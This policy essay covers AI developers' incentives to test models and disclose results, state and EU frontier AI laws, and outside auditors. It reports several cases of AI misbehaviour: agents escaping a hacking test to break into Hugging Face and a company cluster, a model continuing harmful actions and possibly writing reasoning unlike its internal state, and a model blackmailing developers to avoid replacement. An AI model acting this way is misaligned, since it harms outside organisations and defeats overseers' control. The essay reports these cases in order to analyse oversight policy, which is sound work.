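More thorough methods also changed Anthropic's account of its incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational mistakes than to a problem with the models' behavior, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger clues that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Examining the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that what it wrote might not match its internal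 state.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. If it had stopped after the first review, it would have honestly reported a milder conclusion.

Outsiders can't do this kind of work on models like Claude, which people can use but not download, unless the developer gives them access. They also can't easily criticize a company for leaving it out, because there is no standard method that every developer is expected to use.

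### What to keep and whom to tell

Anthropic was able to search for old intrusions because it had kept the transcripts. A company that deleted its test logs after a week would save on storage but could not run such a search later. It might have a good reason for deleting them, such as protecting personal data. Until a company expects a lawsuit, its own rules for deleting logs help determine what anyone can find out.

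A record also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI had evidence in May of agents misusing its systems, but this didn't help the people responding to the outage in July. The company has since introduced clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

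In the Meta litigation, employees suspected that lawyers were deliberately keeping findings from executives. OpenAI's account describes a failure to pass on a warning and to recognize what it meant, which can happen in any large organization, and gives no sign that anyone withheld the warning on purpose. But the practical effect is similar, because the people with the authority to stop the tests didn't have the information.

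### What followed the disclosures

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI says the work has caused significant costs and delays. These costs came mainly from dealing with the problem, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided them by keeping the incident secret unless it had also left the problem unfixed.

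It is unclear whether US state laws required OpenAI to report its incident, but both companies' incidents drew the attention of the European Commission. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said its first requests to AI companies covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

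On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

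The companies may have a defense under the AI Act's research exemption. Some lawyers argue that it applies because the models were being tested when they broke into other organizations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

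A broad exemption would make it less risky for developers to run tests and search their logs, but it would leave the Commission with little power over how they run tests that can hurt other people. If the Commission investigates instead, it could avoid discouraging searches by treating the lack of containment as the offense and giving companies credit for finding and reporting the problem themselves.

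The two companies faced different incentives. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, so OpenAI might have been exposed even if it had said nothing. The organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic searched its logs voluntarily, published what it found, urged other developers to do the same, and now faces a possible investigation. Arnold and Llerena warn more generally that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. This may discourage other developers from searching their own logs.

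### What prompted the June 2026 export-control order

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their release. The events leading up to the order suggest that the company was restricted for some reason other than what it knew about its own product, despite first appearances.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted organizations could use Mythos 5. On June 11 Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and when it didn't, the government imposed export controls on June 12.

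The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government hasn't published the order, and accounts of why it was issued differ. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Under either account, Anthropic didn't trigger the order by reporting a bad result of its own. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times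 and that the government hadn't objected.

The model's known capabilities did matter. An official told Axios that the government didn't consider other companies' models a threat to national security because they didn't reach Mythos's level. A developer could conclude that it is safer not to demonstrate that its model is that powerful.

But not testing would have given Anthropic little protection, because Amazon's researchers had access to the released model and could look for weaknesses themselves. Anthropic's own tests also helped it respond to their report. It found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had identified, and it built a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

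The order therefore gives developers another reason to search for weaknesses before outsiders find them. Anyone with access can test a released model, so a developer gains little from not knowing its weaknesses. This is less true of internal logs, which often only the developer can read.

### Why developers test anyway

Developers use test results to build better products. OpenAI and Anthropic say they test hacking ability partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. They also sell to businesses that could lose files or money if an agent misbehaved, and a developer that finds the problem first can fix it before customers leave.

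A developer can also be the victim of its own AI agents. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. OpenAI would have wanted to know about that even without a legal requirement or a customer's request.

Many developers have published policies promising to test new models for certain dangers before release. A company that quietly stopped testing would risk being caught breaking a public promise. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that companies may want to be seen as the best in the industry, particularly if competitors are publishing evidence of good practice.

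Alarming results can be good publicity. Leicht points out that a test showing that a model could help with a cyberattack also shows that the model is very capable, which appeals to investors and customers. Drug companies don't have this advantage, because side effects don't make a drug more appealing.

The publicity is hard to control, though. In 2025 Anthropic reported that in some tests its Claude Opus 4 model had blackmailed developers who were trying to replace it. Stein-Perlman presumed the company hadn't expected so much attention. The attention evidently didn't stop Anthropic from later publishing a longer study of such behavior.

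These reasons are strongest for capabilities that impress people and faults that customers would notice. A developer has less reason to read millions of old logs, or to test how an internal model behaves when it gets stuck on an impossible task.

### Whether a developer has skipped a test to avoid disclosing the result

The public accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show that either company left anything untested or unrecorded to avoid disclosing it. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that went wrong. Extending the monitors would have taken money and computing power, and the company may have considered those tests less urgent. Anthropic was mistaken about its test environment. In the Raine case, the family alleges that OpenAI rushed its safety tests. Rushing them would have saved time whether or not anyone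 had to see the results.

Arnold and Llerena don't name a company that skipped an assessment to avoid a reporting duty.

This evidence can't rule out that motive either, because a company would be unlikely to admit to it in its own incident report. A document showing that managers had planned and funded a test, then canceled it after someone warned that they would have to disclose the result, would be more convincing. Researchers could also check whether developers at several companies cut back on tests with reportable results when a new disclosure duty took effect, but kept running similar tests whose results could stay private. Cost alone would be a poor explanation for that pattern.

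## What AI laws require developers to test, and what they only require them to report

The law partly determines whether an AI developer gains anything by leaving a danger untested. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable models, and the European Union has the AI Act. All four laws require developers to report certain dangers, but only the EU's directly requires them to test. The state laws instead make large developers publish a safety policy and follow it, so these laws mostly require the tests that each developer has promised to run.

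### Federal rules in the United States

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies training very large AI models to share their red-team results with the federal government. A federal standards agency was supposed to write guidance on how to run these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already conducted on certain dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons, so a company that had run none had no results to share. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

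No federal law now generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior or alarming new abilities before they cause harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Some broader laws cover particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that claims its product is safe while hiding known weaknesses. But a company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and no customer or investor was affected.

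In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If officials tested the models themselves, they could find dangers that the developer hadn't looked for. But in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so developers can't yet learn from public documents what the government expects them to test.

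Senators are also considering a bill that would make AI companies show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would be hard for a developer that had never tested its model, so the bill would give developers a reason to test. Another federal bill would make companies report dangerous behavior by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight, but companies could report only the behavior they had noticed.

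### How the four laws compare

The three state laws follow a common template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

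In all three states, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The laws address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

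The EU's safety rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. The experts who led the drafting of these rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. But in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

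| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
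| Required tests | Those in the developer's own framework | Those in the developer's own framework | Those in the developer's own framework | Evaluations for each systemic risk |
| Standard for tests | None | None | None | At least state of the art |
| What the public sees | Framework; summaries of risk assessments at each release | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
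| What the government gets | Summaries of any assessments of internal use | As in California | As in California | Full framework and model reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | As in New York | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

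### What the states leave to the developer

California's SB 53 (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its employees use. The law doesn't list any tests, set a minimum amount of elicitation, or mention testing with safeguards off. A developer has to describe how it incorporates recognized standards and best practices, but it doesn't have to meet any particular one.

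When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework and of their results. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A well-funded start-up could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world, and none of the three state laws would require it to assess the model's dangers. It would have to report serious incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so.

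The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, so a vague framework is more likely to break the law. A state office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. The act doesn't mention whether the office can require particular tests, though it could presumably ask developers which tests they ran.

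The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer's internal controls work and whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. An auditor who finds that the developer skipped a promised test has to report it if the lapse is material. The auditor doesn't have to run tests or judge whether the developer promised enough of them.

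### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that sign its safety chapter can meet their duties under Article 55. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies.

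A talk published as *The EU Code of Practice* lists four dangers that every signatory to the code must address: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A signatory can't leave out the ones it would rather not study, and it must conduct a full risk assessment before releasing a model. Its evaluations must go beyond a fixed list of questions and include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior.

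According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, according to the institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

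By the time it releases a model, the company has to send the European Commission's AI Office a report with all the relevant results and an explanation of how it elicited the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show whether the test made sense, but they won't reveal much about rare behavior. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, five samples have only about a 10 percent chance of including a success.

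A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for the chance that its tests missed something. Weak testing should therefore make a release harder to justify, as it did under the cautious rule in the earlier example. But the developer chooses the criteria and judges the risks itself. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model, although since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall.

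Companies also can't rely on an old test indefinitely. A signatory must update its report if, for example, better evaluation methods undermine its earlier assessment. It generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

### Whether the laws reward weak assessments

As Arnold and Llerena warned, a company can benefit from assessing less if the law requires it to report risk assessments but sets no minimum requirements. They were writing mainly about unreleased models.

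All three state laws require a large developer to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Under that clause alone, a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send.

The framework makes it harder to skip the assessment altogether, because the developer must describe in it how it assesses risks from internal use, and then do what it described. But the developer can promise very little. It could promise to give its research managers a short questionnaire once a year, do so, and send the state a one-page summary. That might well comply with California's law, but neither the state nor the company would learn much.

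Because New York requires detail, a developer would find it harder to hide how weak the questionnaire was. New York's office must also agree to any change from the three-month schedule, whereas California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule itself. In Illinois, an auditor could find out that a developer had never handed out the questionnaire. But if the developer had done so, the auditor could report that the developer had followed its framework, even if the questionnaire revealed little.

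Arnold and Llerena's argument is weakest for models released in the EU, because the code specifies the main risks to assess and sets a "state of the art" standard for the tests. Developers can still argue about what meets that standard.

The EU code has a similar gap for models that only employees use. During development, signatories can use lighter evaluations that don't have to meet the code's full testing standard. They choose when to run these evaluations, though they must justify the timing in their framework. The results help determine whether a fuller assessment is needed, so a developer that tests lightly and finds nothing may never have to test more thoroughly. It is also unsettled how far the AI Act covers unreleased models.

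The laws differ much more in their penalties than in their wording. In the earlier example with a lenient regulator, a free test cost the developer $9.6 million on average. Even if the developer had promised to run that test, it would be better off skipping it and paying a $1 million fine. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, so even a 2 percent chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of the test. A lawsuit by a state attorney general could also damage a company's reputation, which might matter more to the company than the fine.

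Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for assessments. They also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that governments can learn about problems without punishing the companies that found them. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials might still guess which company a report came from. The states already exempt reports on internal use from public records laws, which reduces the harm a bad result does to the company. But Arnold and Llerena also want governments to share what they learn with officials who can act on it, and wider circulation gives developers more to fear from a bad result.

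### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but all three states define a critical safety incident the same way.

The laws list four kinds of incident. One is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Two others require death or bodily injury, one caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model and the other by the developer losing control of it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and the financial damage was limited, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that none of these three applies.

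The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is hard to say whether they deceived the company or just used every available means to complete the task. Arnold and Llerena note that it was unclear from early public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on these tests, so any attempt at concealment was harder to notice. More generally, a developer that monitors its models less will have less evidence of deception and so fewer incidents that it clearly has to report.

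The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI hadn't designed its hacking test to see whether the models would escape and attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do, and that this incident fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But the law requires evidence of greater risk, not actual harm. The states list cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the dangers, and this one succeeded against a real company. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the incident meets the requirement.

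Companies may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before they can tell whether it meets this definition. Arnold and Llerena object that this reverses the proper order, since reports are meant to bring out such information. The definition also gives companies a reason not to investigate, because they might find a fact that makes the incident reportable.

New York and Illinois limit this problem by starting the 72-hour reporting period once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But in all three states, a developer that hasn't noticed an incident has no deadline to meet. If OpenAI did have to report the breach, the report would need little more than the date, a short description and the reason the breach qualified. OpenAI wouldn't have to explain how secure the test environment was or whether there had been earlier warnings.

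The EU code has a much lower threshold for reporting. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if they only have reasonable grounds to suspect that the model caused it. They don't have to establish that the model was deceptive or that anyone was hurt. They also have to look for serious incidents, for example by checking media reports, research papers and incident databases. A signatory that never looked could therefore break its commitments without knowing of any incidents. Whether the EU's rules cover the Hugging Face breach still depends on the disputed exemption for research.

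### When a developer's own promises become law

The state laws can also require tests that lawmakers never specified. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three times that year.

The accusation is based on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May to comply with the law. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised to assess every new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it one of three risk tiers for each danger. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them.

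OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published evaluations of these models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber danger. The company said the older policy remains the foundation of its safety work, and the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. The Midas Project replied that the older policy doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

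OpenAI may have assessed loss of control without publishing the result, or it may consider some of its other tests equivalent, so the missing tiers don't prove that it left anything untested. If OpenAI never made the assessments, it failed to follow its framework, and if it made them but left them out of its release reports, it failed to publish summaries that the law requires. California can fine a company for either failure.

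Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines, so the Midas Project can't sue for them. The maximum would be $3 million if a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier separately, for a total of 12 violations.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to assign risk tiers. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder. But once OpenAI published its framework, the law required it to make the assessments it had promised. A company that must follow its framework can't excuse a missing assessment by saying it had no results to report.

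The developer can remove that requirement by rewriting the framework. OpenAI could drop the tiers without anyone's permission, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's wording appears to let a company change its framework, release a model and publish the change a few weeks later. A new version wouldn't excuse earlier violations, and it would still have to describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, which the law defines to include a model evading its developer's control.

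A signatory to the EU code has less freedom to change its framework. It must keep the framework at least state of the art, explain each change, and give the AI Office the updated version within five business days. It also can't remove loss of control from the risks it assesses.

The complaint against OpenAI may lead other developers to promise less. The Midas Project could identify missing assessments because OpenAI had described them specifically. If the company had promised only "appropriate assessments", it would have been much harder to accuse. Developers still have reasons to make detailed promises, such as reassuring customers, but under the state laws, breaking one could be a violation.

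### The ban on false statements about risk

California also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as do New York and Illinois. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer is protected if it made the statement honestly and had reasonable grounds for it at the time.

One objection to the ban on misleading statements is that it rewards developers for saying less about risk. Suppose a developer's tests give mixed results, and its researchers want to publish a post saying the danger is probably low. The company's lawyers might warn that the attorney general could call the post misleading if the researchers turned out to be wrong. The company can avoid that legal risk by publishing nothing. If it had never run the tests, it would also have no internal results to contradict its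 public statements.

A large developer must publish its framework and, with each new model, summaries of its assessments and their results, so it can't stay silent. Leaving the worst result out of a summary could be misleading. The good-faith exception also protects honest mistakes. For instance, Anthropic first described its July incidents more mildly than it did after further research. A company in that position would be protected if its first account had been reasonable.

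This reply works well for the reports the law requires, but those cover only the assessments in the developer's framework. The objection is stronger for research papers, blog posts and interviews, because these are voluntary. Much of what the public knows about the July incidents comes from accounts the companies chose to publish. Still, a $1 million fine is small for the largest developers, so the ban alone probably won't silence them.

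The ban may also encourage some testing, because a developer that tells customers its model is safe needs a reasonable basis for the claim and may not have one if it never tested the model. A developer that doesn't need to reassure anyone can avoid this requirement by making no safety claim.

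## Outside testers and protection for those who report bad results

Governments can encourage testing without telling developers which tests to run. They can let someone outside the company decide whether to test, or reduce the consequences the company faces for a bad result.

Outside testing doesn't solve the problem if the developer can refuse it without losing anything. The developer that skipped its own free test under the lenient regulator would turn away a free outside tester for the same reason.

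### Four kinds of outside tester

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests unreleased models when their developers agree. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, internal security information and early safeguards to attack. Anthropic changed its defenses because of what they found. The institute also publishes unwelcome results, such as its August 2026 report of 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents across 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5.

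Paid auditors, like those Illinois will require from 2028, work for the company they examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually arrange outside assessments through private contracts and can strongly influence their timing, scope and publication.

Embedded assessors work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can read logs, interview staff and follow up on anything unexpected. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, inspectors already work on site in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production. The first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

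Some testers don't tell the company that they are testing. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, has long sent staff undercover as ordinary members of the public, and it ran covert tests again in 2026. Covert testing is useful when a product might behave differently under inspection. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars switched on the full pollution controls only during official tests, and researchers noticed the extra pollution when they drove the cars on ordinary roads. A tester who looks like a customer also gives an AI model fewer clues that it is being tested.

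| Tester | What the tester can examine | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees or a law requires access | Mostly the institute | Mostly the institute |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Often the client, unless a law or standard sets the scope | Often the client |
| Embedded assessor | Internal systems, staff and documents | The assessor, within an agreed scope | The assessor, though the company may redact |
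| Unannounced tester | What an ordinary customer can use | The tester | The tester |

Outside testers who work without the company's agreement have the most freedom but the least access. Someone posing as a customer can't see a model that only employees use, or read six months of old logs. An assessor embedded in the company can do both, but only under terms the company has accepted.

### Auditors chosen by the client

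An audit makes a good result more believable, so the company gains more by passing, but it may still not want a demanding auditor. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing an audit. If the developer can hire three auditors, each with the same independent chance of missing the danger, and publish only the best report, the chance of getting at least one pass rises to 49 percent.

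A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' incentives can matter. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

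The auditors in Gujarat measured things like smoke particles, which others could measure again. An AI auditor's judgment that a developer's safeguards are adequate is harder to check, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and set their own criteria instead of confirming the company's. Another body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These measures will take time to build, and few people can do this work yet.

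### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

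Earlier terms gave companies more control. In the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each withdraw at any point. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that predated the October announcement and allowed Anthropic to redact any part of the review or block it altogether. Anthropic did neither, but reviewers who know a company has that power may soften their findings in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

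In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since a description of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same, but readers can't check whether it explains every redaction.

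METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, including an unwelcome one. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the danger that AI would take over much of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

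METR's right to mention redactions partly serves the same purpose as a public registry of clinical trials. Anthropic can't remove an important finding and pretend it never existed, because METR can say that something important is missing. But the public has to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. In an earlier review, published in October 2025, METR went further and commented publicly on Anthropic's redaction decisions, having seen the report with and without the redactions.

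*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving companies a narrow right to redact sensitive information while the assessor keeps editorial control, so that a company can't remove a finding just because it looks bad. It also recommends that companies give a reason when they deny a request for access. Both rules would make it harder to use confidentiality as an excuse, though the company would still know more than the assessor about what it was withholding.

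Embedded assessment mainly stops a developer from choosing not to look. If assessors can read the logs whenever they like, the company gains little by leaving them unread, and it would rather find an intrusion itself than hear about it from METR. This works only if the assessors have enough time and access. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

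METR also depends on companies' continued cooperation. According to METR's *Updates*, it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably wouldn't close if one company stopped working with it. But that funding can't secure access if a company no longer wants to give it. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, and a voluntary commitment is harder to keep when the findings are serious.

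### The model that the UK institute didn't get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first letting the UK institute test it, though comparable US organizations got access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

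According to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. The announcement gave no separate explanation for leaving out the institute.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on September 24, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US officials had tested them. An administration official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

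That account leaves some questions open. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. It had also tested Mythos 5, which was likewise restricted to selected US organizations, and Ticong asks why Mythos 5.1 was different. The institute had just published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5, which could suggest a motive. But Anthropic is unlikely to have been trying to stay ignorant, because it gave US testers access to the new model, ran its own simulations and published the poor results. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulation runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5.

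On October 12 the UK government said the institute would keep its early access after all. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, was confident about the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

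The institute lost access for reasons that may have had little to do with what its tests would find. Voluntary testing has this weakness even if every developer is eager to learn about its models. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A UK law could require tests before a model went on sale in Britain, but it would be hard to apply to a model that an American company offered only to American customers.

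### When official testing replaces testing by rivals

Rivals can be good at finding faults because they have the skills and stand to gain customers. In June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own models, told US officials about a way it had found around Fable 5's safeguards.

Erica Plambeck and Terry Taylor's *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (2019) models companies that test competitors' products in the hope of having them blocked from sale. In the model, when a regulator does its own testing, competitors test less, and companies may then put less effort into meeting the standard.

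To see why, suppose that 20 percent of products break a safety rule, a test costs a rival $1 million, and the rival gains $10 million from getting a competitor's product blocked. A test then brings in $2 million on average, so rivals test everything and catch every violation. Now suppose the regulator tests 60 percent of products itself. A rival's test matters only for the other 40 percent, and if the rival can't tell which those are, its average gain falls to $800,000, less than the cost of the test. Rivals stop testing, and the share of violations caught falls from 100 to 60 percent.

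Companies now have less to fear from breaking the rule. Rivals would start testing again only if more than a quarter of products broke it. A regulator could avoid this problem by testing only to check evidence that competitors bring to it.

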